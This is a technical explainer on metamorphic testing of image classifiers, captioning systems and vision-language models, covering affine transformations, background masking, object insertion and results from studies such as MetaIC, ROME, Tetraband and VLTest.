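# Metamorphic testing of image classifiers and captioning systems with affine changes, background replacement and object insertion

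## How can an image model be tested without knowing the right answer?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software without a list of correct answers. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as the change implies they should be. Its inventors introduced the method in 1998, using array searches and an equation solver as examples. Researchers have since applied it to image models, mainly classifiers, which pick a label for a photograph from a fixed list, and captioning systems, which write a sentence about it. According to *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), Facebook uses such captions as alternative text for users' photos, and Microsoft's Edge browser uses them to help visually impaired people understand images on the web. A wrong caption can mislead someone who can't easily check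 it.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Here, that system is an image classifier or a captioning system. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a given test input. For some programs, this is almost impossible. Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, the kind people write to find an answer that nobody has yet.

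Anyone can see that "cat" is the wrong label for a picture of a dog. A person can therefore serve as the oracle for an image classifier, but human checking is expensive. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the method's first twenty years, counts an oracle that exists but is too expensive to use as part of the oracle problem. Labelled collections of photographs let testers reuse human judgments, but they cover only the photographs in them, and a good score on them is weak reassurance. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best captioning models already matched people on the standard scoring measure. It also cites a caption for a photograph of Barack Obama and his wife that mentioned only a man in a suit talking on a phone.

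### Checking two answers against each other

The usual way into the idea is the sine function, which Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call the prototypical example. Suppose a program P computes sines, and for x = 12 it returns −0.5366. Is that right? Without a second source the tester can't say. But a mathematical identity holds for every x:

sin(x + π) = −sin(x)

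So the tester runs P again on 12 + π, about 15.1416, and checks for +0.5366. If P returns 0.5129, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the true value of either sine, but can't tell which output is wrong.

A tester learns little when the check passes. A program that computed cosines by mistake would pass for every x, because cos(x + π) = −cos(x) as well. Adding the identity sin(−x) = −sin(x) catches the cosine program, but a program that returns twice the sine still passes both. Each relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, which is why Chen and colleagues write in their review that the method alleviates the oracle problem but can never completely solve it. Still, the review cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle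 could have detected. That figure can't be assumed to hold for neural networks, but it explains why testers use the method.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu founded the method in their 1998 report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers studied the tests that exposed errors but mostly ignored the ones that passed, and argued that passed tests could be used to create new ones. One of their examples is a binary search, a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. They planted a bug that makes the program skip an element whenever it moves into the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, the buggy program correctly returns position 6. They proposed searching next for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

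Segura and colleagues point to similar checks from before 1998, which tested numerical programs against identities. By their account, the 1998 proposal generalized the idea by allowing the relation between outputs to be an inequality, a subset or anything else that must hold. For instance, a web search with an extra keyword should return no more results than the same search without it. This generality matters a great deal for captions, where testing for plain equality is close to useless.

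### One photograph of a dog

A tester starts with a photograph of a dog lying on a sofa, called the source image, and rotates it by ten degrees to produce the follow-up image. The rotation is the input transformation, and the relationship the tester expects between the two outputs is the output relation. Together they form a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (Xie, Li and Chen, 2023) describes its tests in this way. If f is the system under test, s the source image and T the transformation, the tester computes f(s) and f(T(s)) and checks whether the output relation holds between them.

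This is easy with a classifier, because its output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. In the ordinary single-label case, the probabilities sum to 1 and the label with the highest probability is the answer (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*). Some classifiers can give a photograph several labels. Their probabilities needn't sum to 1, and every label above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts. Suppose a single-label classifier gives "dog" 0.91 for the source image and 0.84 for the follow-up image. The top label hasn't changed, so for most purposes the classifier passes the test. A stricter test could also require the probabilities to stay close, but the tester would then have to justify how close.

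An invariance relation is an output relation that requires the answer to stay the same. *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) gives the example of a mug, which remains a mug after someone blurs the picture or changes its contrast. A directional relation requires the answer to change in a stated way. If the tester paints over the dog and leaves the sofa, the classifier should replace the label "dog" or at least give it a lower probability. If the tester pastes in a cat, the caption should now mention a cat.

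Captions are harder to compare than class labels because two correct captions can share few words. Suppose the system outputs "a dog lying on a couch" for the source image and "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" after the rotation. Both are right, but a test that demands identical captions will report an error. Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens when they evaluated MetaIC, their method of testing captions by inserting objects. For comparison, they borrowed four alterations from an earlier image-testing tool (blur, brightness, contrast and shear), demanded the same caption before and after, and had two people inspect every reported pair. Depending on the captioning system and the alteration, only 12.9% to 41.2% of the reports contained a real captioning error. For MetaIC, which compares the objects named in the captions, the figure was 84.9% to 98.4%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge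 that the comparison isn't clean, because the two approaches also alter the images differently. Inserting an object probably causes more real errors than brightening the picture does, and that alone would raise MetaIC's figure. Still, a test saves little labour when up to seven in eight of its reports are false alarms.

The usual fix is to reduce each caption to its object set, the set of object classes it names. Software tags the nouns, and the tester compares sets instead of sentences. Both captions above then give {dog, sofa}, provided the software treats "couch" and "sofa" as one class. The ROME software of Yu and colleagues also has a rule that stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Object sets discard much of the information in a caption, however. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" have the same object set, so comparing sets can't catch a system that confuses them.

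Many newer systems contain a large language model, which can return different text for the same prompt on two runs. In their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that this can happen even at settings meant to remove the randomness. A difference between the captions for the original and rotated photographs may therefore have nothing to do with the rotation. A sensible precaution is to caption the original several times first and see how much the captions vary.

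### Violations, failures and faults

A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks the output relation. A failure is a single output that is wrong for its image. A fault is the defect that causes a failure. In an image model, it may be in the code, the training data or the learned parameters. If the classifier labels the tilted dog a cat, that label is a failure, and the fault might be that the training photographs contained hardly any tilted dogs.

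A classifier can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. If it labels a picture of some other animal "cat" both before and after a rotation, the relation holds even though both labels are wrong. Captioning systems can also make errors that a relation misses. ROME, by Yu and colleagues, tests them by removing objects from a photograph and filling in the gap. In one example, the original photograph shows several vases in a stone window, and the model captioned it correctly. With one vase removed, the caption became "A group of balls sitting in a stone window". This violates the relation, because removing a vase can't add balls. In another altered version, only one vase was left, but the caption mentioned two. Comparing the sets of objects in the captions misses this error because both sets contain "vase".

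A violation by itself doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong, but it's usually the one for the altered image. Of the 16,825 reports that people confirmed in the MetaIC experiments, Yu and colleagues attribute only 120 to mistakes in the captions of the original photographs.

Sometimes neither output is wrong, and the report is a false positive. In the same experiments a correct caption called an inserted bird a "parrot", a word missing from the software's list of classes. In another pair, "person" became "woman" after the insertion of a cow. Precision measures how rare such cases are:

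precision = reported violations that contain a real error ÷ all reported violations

On Microsoft's commercial captioning service, when the inserted object didn't overlap anything else in the picture, MetaIC reported 888 violations and people confirmed 858 of them, a precision of 96.6%. Precision doesn't account for the errors a test misses. Recall, the share of all errors that the test reports, does, but it takes much more work to measure because someone must also inspect the pairs that passed.

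In the sine program, a violation proves a fault because the identity is a theorem. The relation that a rotated photo of a dog should still be labelled "dog" rests on judgement, and researchers dispute how much a violation of such a relation proves.

### What rotating or stretching does to a picture

Rotation, scaling, stretching, shearing and shifting all belong to one family, the affine transformations. Each of them moves the point at position x to a new position

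x' = Ax + b

where x and x' are pairs of coordinates, A is a two-by-two matrix and b is a fixed shift. Straight lines stay straight, and parallel lines stay parallel. The matrix determines which kind of change it is:

| Transformation | Rows of A | Where the point (x, y) goes, with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by angle θ | (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ) | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) |
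| Scaling by p across and q up | (p, 0) and (0, q) | (px, qy) |
| Horizontal shear by k | (1, k) and (0, 1) | (x + ky, y) |

Scaling with unequal p and q is called stretching. A pure shift, or translation, sets A to the identity matrix and uses only b. Multiplying the matrices of two changes combines them, and the order matters.

For example, rotating the point (100, 0) by 30 degrees moves it to (100 × cos 30°, 100 × sin 30°), or about (86.6, 50). This rotation is around the origin, which in image files is normally the top left corner. To rotate a photograph around its centre c instead, the software applies the rotation matrix A and then adds the shift b = c − Ac, which keeps the centre in place.

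An affine map moves points without deleting any, so cropping, which deletes points, isn't one. In practice, affine maps are nearly always combined with cropping, because the frame stays fixed while the picture moves. When a stretched picture overflows the frame, Xie and colleagues discard the excess. Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves dark wedges along the edges, which no ordinary photograph has, so they crop those away too.

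Trimming the borders of a rotated image can remove much of the picture. If a square photograph is turned by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the largest upright square that fits inside has sides 1/(cos θ + sin θ) times the original length. That square keeps about 54% of the area at 30 degrees and about 75% at 10 degrees. A rotation test with trimmed borders is therefore partly a cropping test, and it may cut off part of an object near the edge, such as a dog's head. Xie and colleagues limit rotation to 30 degrees either way for this sort of reason. They class cropping, stretching and rotation together as reduction-based transformations, which change the whole image and may remove content but add none.

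The table below gives the output relation for each family of transformations. The background row and the classifier relation in the removal row follow Tian and colleagues. The caption relations for insertion, removal and reduction are simplified from MetaIC, ROME and Xie's method, respectively.

| Input transformation | Expected output relation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Affine change with the objects still in view | Same label; same object set in the caption | Invariance |
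| Background replacement | Same label, since the object itself is untouched | Invariance |
| Object insertion | New object set = old object set plus the inserted class | Directional |
| Object removal | Classifier: another label, or the same label with less certainty. Caption: no new classes, and only removed classes may drop out | Directional |
| Reduction (cropping, or stretching and rotation with cropping) | Objects named before and still in view stay in the caption; objects cut out of view disappear from it | Invariance if everything named stays in view, otherwise directional |

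## Which rotations, shifts and flips should leave a classifier's answer unchanged?

With f again standing for the classifier, the invariance relation for an affine change T of a source image x is

f(T(x)) = f(x)

The relation applies only when both images have the same correct label, which depends on how much T changes the image. A handwritten 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it becomes a 9, and a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong. The tester therefore has to limit the size of the change, θ, which might be an angle or a number of pixels. If T_θ is a change of size θ, the classifier should satisfy f(T_θ(x)) = f(x) for every θ in a range where the correct label stays the same. Outside that range, a changed answer isn't evidence of an error.

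### Where the label stops holding

The safe range depends on what is in the picture. A half turn leaves a 0 looking the same but turns a 6 into a 9. The content also matters for flips, which are affine changes that reverse one axis. A left-right flip sends (x, y) to (−x, y), and an upside-down flip sends it to (x, −y). A left-right flip is harmless for a car, which just faces the other way, but it turns the letter b into a d.

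An upside-down car is a harder case. It's still a car, so the right answer hasn't changed and the relation formally applies. But a classifier used to monitor a car park may never receive such a picture, and its owner may not care if it fails on one. Software that sorts photographs of road accidents does need to recognise overturned cars. Whether a failure matters depends on what the classifier is for, so the tester can't decide by looking at the image.

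For vision-language models, which take an image and a text and usually answer in words, the safe range also depends on the question. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of how stable such models are, treats questions about spatial relations as a partial exception to its invariance tests, since a rotation or shift can alter the frame of reference. For example, a large rotation may change the answer to "Is the cup left of the plate?"

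Text is the extreme case, since 86 turned upside down reads 98. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) showed pictures of text to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked what string they would read if the image were rotated by 180 degrees. No model got more than 2.34% right with the basic prompt, or more than 2.92% with any of four other prompts, one of which spelled out the rule for reversing the characters. Testers therefore can't rely on models of this kind to work out the expected answer for a rotated picture of text.

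### How testers set the limits

Researchers mostly set these limits by eye. In *Models of Computational Profiles*, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) do this for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. They start with a deliberately wide range for rotation, scaling or shifting and apply random values from it to a sample of images. Then they check which results have lost their meaning, narrow the range, and repeat until they have a lower and an upper bound. This method is sensible and takes little effort, but the bounds depend on the judgement of whoever inspects the images.

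Tambon and colleagues add an automatic check based on the model's own uncertainty. They run each image through the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and average the outputs, which gives a measure of certainty between 0 and 1. Then they count how many images exceed each certainty level t. Call this count u for normal images and l for images of noise. A set of transformations is acceptable if its own count stays above

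C(t) = ½[(1 − t³)u + (1 + t³)l]

At t = 0 this threshold is halfway between the levels for normal images and noise, and it drops to the noise level as t approaches 1. The check needs no human, and it evaluates a transformation over a whole dataset instead of one image at a time. But it relies on the model under test. If the model gives uncertain predictions for tilted mugs because its training set contained hardly any, the check may reject tilted mugs that people recognise easily, which are the images a tester would most like to keep.

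Rotation limits differ widely between studies. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, stop at 30 degrees so that the altered images still look like the originals. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) also uses 30 degrees to test vision-language models, and enlarges the frame so that the rotation cuts nothing off. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, allow only the few degrees of tilt that a moving robot might produce. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, go up to 90 degrees, partly to find out where a classifier starts to fail.

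| Study | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousaf and colleagues | ±5° | ±3%, sideways | 0.7 to 1.3 | ±0.15 |
| Tambon and colleagues | ±10° | ±2 pixels | 0.9 to 1.1 | ±0.1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ±30° | about ±10% | none | none |
| *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* | −30° and 30° only | ±16 pixels, sideways | 0.9 | none |
| Spieker and Gotlieb | ±90° | none | none | ±45° |

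The shear column mixes two units. A shear of 0.15 moves the top edge of the picture sideways relative to the bottom edge by 15% of the picture's height, while a shear of 45 degrees moves it by the full height. Violation rates from studies with such different limits aren't comparable, and a high rate may only mean that the tester set wide limits.

Limits set for one change at a time also may not hold when changes are combined. Wildandyawan and Nishi (2020), in *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*, took ten printed digits that three classifiers all read correctly. They applied six distortions together (rotation, shear, blur in two directions, noise and erosion of the strokes), each at three strengths, which made 7,290 images. Only rotation and shear are affine. The classifiers misread 23.28% of the images on average. That figure can't be broken down by distortion, and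 some of the most heavily distorted digits may be hard for people to read too.

### Small rotations are enough to mislead a classifier

Around 2017 many researchers worried about adversarial examples, images with tiny, carefully computed pixel changes that make a classifier fail. Engstrom and colleagues asked whether ordinary rotations and shifts, which can occur without an attacker, would also make classifiers fail. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to about a tenth of its size, and filled the empty space with black. They tested convolutional networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

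One of the two main tests rotated and shifted each image by random amounts. The other tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every combination right.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | After one random change | After the worst change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
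| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

The last column is a harsh standard, because 775 attempts will expose even a rare error. But a tester needs far fewer, as the worst of ten random changes reduced accuracy to 47.8% on ImageNet and 20.1% on CIFAR-10.

The classifier's failures aren't explained by part of the object leaving the frame. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with enough black canvas that nothing could fall off the edge, and trained new classifiers on such images. Worst-case accuracy was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet figure was well below the one without the added canvas.

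The rotation angles that mislead a classifier are scattered, so it can fail at a small angle and recover at a larger one. A tester who tries only −30 and 30 degrees can miss failures in between.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy on digits from 26.0% to 95.8%. On ImageNet it raised it only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised ImageNet's worst-case accuracy to 52.8%, without any loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

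### Why a shift of one pixel can change the label

Convolutional networks were expected to be robust to shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changes the top label, using six networks and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. This is a metamorphic test, although the paper doesn't call it one.

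Azulay and Weiss's results depend on how they made each pair of images. When they cut a square out of the photograph, then cut a second square shifted diagonally by one pixel, the top label changed in 5% to 14% of cases for the five networks they tabulate. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed in 11% to 29% of cases. They also tried filling in the background with nearby colours, and enlarging the shrunken picture by a pixel instead of moving it. They acknowledge the criticism that the networks weren't trained on small pictures on black backgrounds. The lower figures are fairer for ordinary photographs, but even 5% is a lot for a change that nobody can see.

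A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every position of the image and records how strongly each position responds. If the image moves by one pixel, so do the responses. If the network then adds up the responses over all positions, the total stays the same, so the answer can't depend on where the object is.

The trouble is that nearly all such networks skip positions to save computation. Suppose a filter that detects a dog's ear gives these responses along one row:

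0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

If the network keeps only every second response, starting with the second, it keeps 0, 1, 0, and the total is 1. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The network then keeps 0, 0, 0, and the response to the ear is lost. Exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are a multiple of the spacing between kept responses. In InceptionResNetV2, repeated skipping increases that spacing to 60 pixels in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged. Skipping would do less harm if each filter's response were smoother and spread over several neighbouring positions, but Azulay and Weiss found that the later layers of modern networks respond too sharply for this.

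By their account, training on randomly placed crops makes up for the flaw only in images that resemble typical training images, and people tend to frame photographs in much the same way.

Larger training sets have partly fixed this. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test with newer models, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which were both trained on very large image collections. They cut a 224 by 224 pixel window out of a slightly larger image and moved the window, as if the camera had moved slightly. After a random one-pixel shift, DINOv2 kept the label 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older network, ResNet-50. When the tester could pick the worst one-pixel shift for each image, DINOv2 kept the label on 93.5% of images, and on 84.2% with nine-pixel shifts.

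A model's internal representation of an image is less stable than its label. Shifman and Weiss used the list of numbers that a model computes for an image to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class. For nearly 38% of images, some one-pixel shift changed which image was most similar under DINOv2. The measure is sensitive because many of those 1,300 images are probably almost equally similar, so a tiny change can reorder them. The instability still matters because other software often builds on these representations and never uses the label.

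They also offer a simple repair, which uses a fixed scoring rule to select one crop of the image before classification. A shifted copy contains nearly all the same crops, so the rule usually selects the same one and the model receives an identical input. With the better of their two rules, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift on 98.8% of images, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

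### Tetraband learns which change to try

Testing every transformation at every possible angle takes a lot of computation. Spieker and Gotlieb built a tool called Tetraband that learns which change is most likely to alter the label of a given image. They tested a small network, SqueezeNet, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which it classified with 96.6% accuracy. They used four affine transformations (a left-right flip, an upside-down flip, rotation and shear) and three that change colour or sharpness but not geometry (blur, conversion to grey and colour inversion).

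Before using the learning part, they applied the transformations to every image and counted how many in each class had a wrong label afterwards. These are the figures for the affine changes, with rotation and shear set to 30 degrees.

| Class | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Rotation | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.9% | 14.9% | 25.5% | 11.2% |
| Automobile | 1.0% | 74.6% | 37.1% | 5.0% |
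| Bird | 4.1% | 37.8% | 35.4% | 26.7% |
| Cat | 6.7% | 33.1% | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| Deer | 2.2% | 59.1% | 69.0% | 45.5% |
| Dog | 6.8% | 53.9% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Frog | 1.3% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Horse | 2.4% | 92.4% | 60.4% | 40.2% |
| Ship | 0.9% | 72.2% | 42.4% | 19.8% |
| Truck | 2.4% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Average | 3.1% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 30.7% |

Among the changes that aren't affine, inverting the colours gave 36.3% wrong labels, turning the image grey gave 12.1% and blurring it gave 10.5%. All of these figures count wrong labels rather than changed ones, but the two shares can differ by at most 3.4 points, because the classifier was wrong on only 3.4% of the unaltered images.

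After a left-right flip, 3.1% of labels were wrong, which is no worse than the 3.4% with no change at all. Spieker and Gotlieb attribute this to the training data, which already contains objects facing both ways. An upside-down flip produced wrong labels for over half of all images. It caused 74.6% of automobiles and 92.4% of horses to be mislabeled, but only 14.9% of airplanes, which people photograph from many more angles. So the violation rate largely follows what the training photographs contained, though it's hard to see how that explains why a shear caused wrong labels for 55% of trucks and only 5% of automobiles.

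The learning part is a contextual bandit. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff for that option only. A contextual bandit also gets a description of the situation before it picks. In Tetraband, one round goes like this:

1. The tool draws an image, and a separate network turns it into 512 numbers that describe its content.
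2. The bandit uses these numbers to pick one of the seven transformations. For rotation and shear, a further bandit picks the angle in steps of five degrees.
3. The tool applies the change and runs the classifier. If the label differs from the label of the source image, the main bandit gets a payoff of 1, and otherwise 0.
4. The bandit updates its estimates and the next round begins.

The bandits that pick the angles use a different reward, which favours small angles. A label change at five degrees scores 10,000 points, and each further five-degree step halves the score, so ten degrees scores 5,000. The bandits also choose at random in one round out of ten, so that they don't settle on one choice too early.

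After one pass over the 10,000 images, the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was 54.0% when Tetraband learned which transformations to choose and 72.9% when it chose them at random. Learning therefore produced about 1.7 times as many wrong labels. But each round also took about 1.7 times as long (0.1 seconds instead of 0.06), so for a classifier this small and fast, random testing finds about as many errors per second. Learning is worthwhile when each run of the system under test is slow or costly, or when people have to inspect the results. In a second experiment, with a slower system that locates objects, learning added only an eighth to the time.

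A deeper problem is that the main bandit's scoring rewards any changed label, so it increasingly chooses the transformation that changes the most labels, which here is the upside-down flip. That flip's metamorphic relation is also the most open to dispute. The angle results are more useful for improving a classifier. For more than a tenth of the images, a rotation of about ten degrees was enough to change the label, and a hand-held camera can easily tilt that much.

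### Searching for small failing changes in vision-language models

In 2021, Tambon and colleagues searched for combinations of changes that expose many errors, using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with conflicting goals. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards those that another candidate beats on every goal, and recombines and mutates the rest. Each candidate was a set of five recipes, and each recipe was a chain of up to three basic changes, which included blur and contrast as well as affine changes. The search rewarded sets that changed the label of many images, activated many of the network's neurons, and contained recipes that activated different ones. Only the fixed limits and the certainty check described above restricted the size of the changes. On MNIST, at least one recipe in the set changed the label for 76% of images, compared with 21% for randomly assembled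 sets.

MetaVLM, by Yousaf and colleagues, uses the same algorithm on vision-language models, but to find the gentlest changes that do the most damage. The intended use is an underwater robot that collects rubbish and has to tell it apart from animals, plants and other objects. MetaVLM has six transformations. Rotation, scaling, shear and translation are affine. Histogram equalisation, which adjusts contrast, isn't, and neither is downsampling, which throws away resolution. Each candidate solution switches every transformation on or off and sets its strength. The search has two goals, to keep the total change small and to make the difference between the two outputs large. The size of the change is

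Σ |θ − θ₀| / θ_max

where the sum runs over the active transformations, θ₀ is the value that leaves the image alone, and θ_max is the largest allowed deviation from it. Rotating by 2.5 degrees out of a possible 5 and zooming to 1.15 out of a possible 1.3 gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Yousaf and colleagues tested two models that are several years old: BLIP, which returned a count of objects in each category, and CLIP, which returned a confidence score for each category. They used 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly. On each image, they compared the search with random choice on how well it combined small changes with large effects. For CLIP, the search was significantly better on 16 images and random choice on one. For BLIP, the search had a modest advantage, doing better on 11 images and worse on 7, with no clear difference on the other 12.

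BLIP's counts changed easily. Three quarters of MetaVLM's solutions for it used one transformation, and 92.8% of those changed at least one count, compared with 37.8% of randomly chosen single transformations. CLIP was more stable. Among the single transformations that the search found, 73.3% moved some confidence score by at least one percentage point, but only 5.5% moved one by at least three points and none by five. It is debatable whether a one-point shift should count as a violation, since it will rarely change what the robot does.

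The BLIP result also needs caution, because some of the scaling violations are probably false positives. Scaling alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations the search found, more than any other recipe. But if the frame stays the same size, zooming in by a factor of 1.3 cuts away about 41% of the picture. A fish near the edge may disappear, and then a lower count is correct. The relation MetaVLM checks still requires equal counts, so the correct answer is recorded as a violation.

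*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) addresses this difficulty by including a condition in the invariance relation: if the altered input has the same right answer as the original, the model must give that answer. It checks this condition for every failure it reports. None of its transformations is affine. It uses a network to encode an image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192 "visual words", then replaces the most frequent codes with others and decodes the result, which changes textures and shades. A second set of tools rephrases the accompanying question or caption.

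In this check, a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, first decides whether the altered input keeps its expected answer, without access to the output of the model under test. It then judges whether that output is wrong. Of 148,314 outputs that looked wrong, the check confirmed 81.7% as failures. In another 14.8%, the alteration had changed the right answer, even though filters had already removed the riskiest alterations. When only the image changed, the confirmed share was 86% to 92%, depending on the model. The same check would work for rotations and shifts, and would have been a useful addition to MetaVLM.

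VLTest also looks for failures that appear only when the image and the question are both changed. In one example, a model is shown a picture of donuts and asked "What color are the donuts?" It answers "brown", and does so again when either the shading is changed slightly or the question is reworded, but it answers "yellow" when both changes are made. Duan and colleagues report a joint failure only if the model was right on the original and on each single change. They found between 112 and 250 of these per 1,000 joint tests on Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger version of Qwen3-VL had 20% to 29% fewer than the smaller one. These tests combined only changes that had looked harmless on their own, so a tester who checks rotations one at a time, always with the same prompt, probably underestimates how often a model fails in use.

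### Rotation in current multimodal models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models still handle geometric changes poorly. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compared the effects of many kinds of image damage on Qwen3-VL-8B. Spatial changes and resampling turned far more correct answers into wrong ones than even severe changes of brightness or colour did. The benchmark also counts answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is the difference between the two. If 8% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only three points, but a metamorphic test would count all 13% of the answers that changed.

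*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) gave multimodal models two images and asked whether the second could be a rotated version of the first, at angles from 10 to 90 degrees. The models almost never mistook a different image for a rotated copy, but they often failed to recognise a real one. Closed commercial models did better than open ones but still failed. The study also compared the representations that image encoders compute before and after rotation. These stay similar up to about 30 degrees and then become less similar, which gives some support for limiting test rotations to 30 degrees. However, the scattered failures of the older classifiers show that answers can still change at smaller angles.

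For some questions, the right answer should change when the picture is rotated. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify a picture's rotation angle, and a model trained to ignore rotation completely would do badly on it. Training a model to fix invariance violations could therefore make it worse at such questions. A thesis on Gemma-3, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), reports that rotation made the model's image descriptions unstable and that fine-tuning on rotated images fully corrected this. Engstrom and colleagues got much worse results from training on rotated ImageNet images, but they looked for the worst case among 775 changes, which is a far stricter test than a fixed set of rotations.

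## Should a classifier's answer survive a change of background?

A rotation moves an object and its surroundings together, so a changed label doesn't show which of them the classifier was relying on. Changing only the background tests whether the label depends on it. Tian and colleagues cite an animal classifier that gave the label "wolf" to any picture with a bright background. Such a classifier can score well on a labelled collection as long as the wolves in it stand in snow. They also cite an attack in which someone trains a network to give a chosen label whenever a small yellow square appears in the background.

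### Covering the object, or covering everything else

Tian and colleagues explain their method with a photograph of a computer mouse, which a classifier correctly labels "mouse". They make two copies, one with the mouse covered and one with everything else covered. If the classifier recognises the mouse itself, covering it should change the label or lower the classifier's confidence, and the copy showing only the mouse should still be labelled "mouse".

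This gives two metamorphic relations. The object-corrupting relation is directional, because it requires the answer to change or weaken. The object-preserving relation is an invariance relation. Let M(i) be the classifier's output for the source image i, let i_c be the copy with the object corrupted and i_p the copy with the object preserved, and let D be a distance between two outputs. The relations are then

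D(M(i), M(i_c)) ≥ Δ_c

D(M(i), M(i_p)) ≤ Δ_p

where Δ_c and Δ_p are thresholds that the tester chooses. Tian and colleagues keep this simple by letting the distance be only 0 or 1. For the object-preserving relation, D is 0 if the top label stays the same and 1 if it changes, and Δ_p is 0, so any change of label is a violation. For the object-corrupting relation, D is 1 if the label changes, or if it stays the same with lower certainty. Otherwise D is 0, and since Δ_c is 1, that is a violation.

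Certainty here means the gap between the probability of the chosen label l and that of its closest rival:

C = min |p_l − p_j| over all other labels j

Suppose the classifier gives "mouse" 0.70 and its closest rival, "keyboard", 0.20, so its certainty is the difference, 0.50. If covering the mouse changes these scores to 0.72 and 0.10, certainty rises to 0.62 and the relation is violated. If they change to 0.60 and 0.15 instead, certainty falls to 0.45 and the classifier passes, even though it still labels the picture "mouse" when no mouse is visible. The object-corrupting relation is therefore very lenient, because a classifier violates it only if its certainty stays the same or rises when the object is hidden.

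Classifiers that give several labels need a different measure, because a higher probability for one label doesn't force the others down. For a label with probability p, Tian and colleagues use |2p − 1|, the gap between the probability that the label applies and the probability that it doesn't. They cover all the labelled objects in the image at once. If the set of labels stays the same, the relation is violated unless the certainty of every label falls. The object-preserving relation requires exactly the same set of labels. Both conditions are harder to meet than the single-label ones.

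### Why plain colours

Tian and colleagues cover a region with black, grey or white. They run the test once with each colour and report a violation only if at least two of the three runs break the relation. The filled images don't look like real photographs, but they accept this because they want extreme cases. Partial damage would make it hard to decide how much the answer should change. A new scene would add its own features, so a tester couldn't tell whether the label changed because the old background was gone or because of the new one. They also tried DeepFill, a network that fills a gap with plausible content, but it took about 15 seconds per image and left traces of the object.

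The choice of background colours also makes some difference. They repeated the test on one network, VGG16, with 15 colours and a majority of eight. The two sets of verdicts had a strong statistical association, so they concluded that three colours are enough. Using three is reasonable for estimating how common violations are, but less so for judging a single image. Of the 232 answers that broke the object-corrupting relation with three colours, 63 no longer did with 15. The object-preserving relation had 5,394 violations with three colours and 6,612 with 15.

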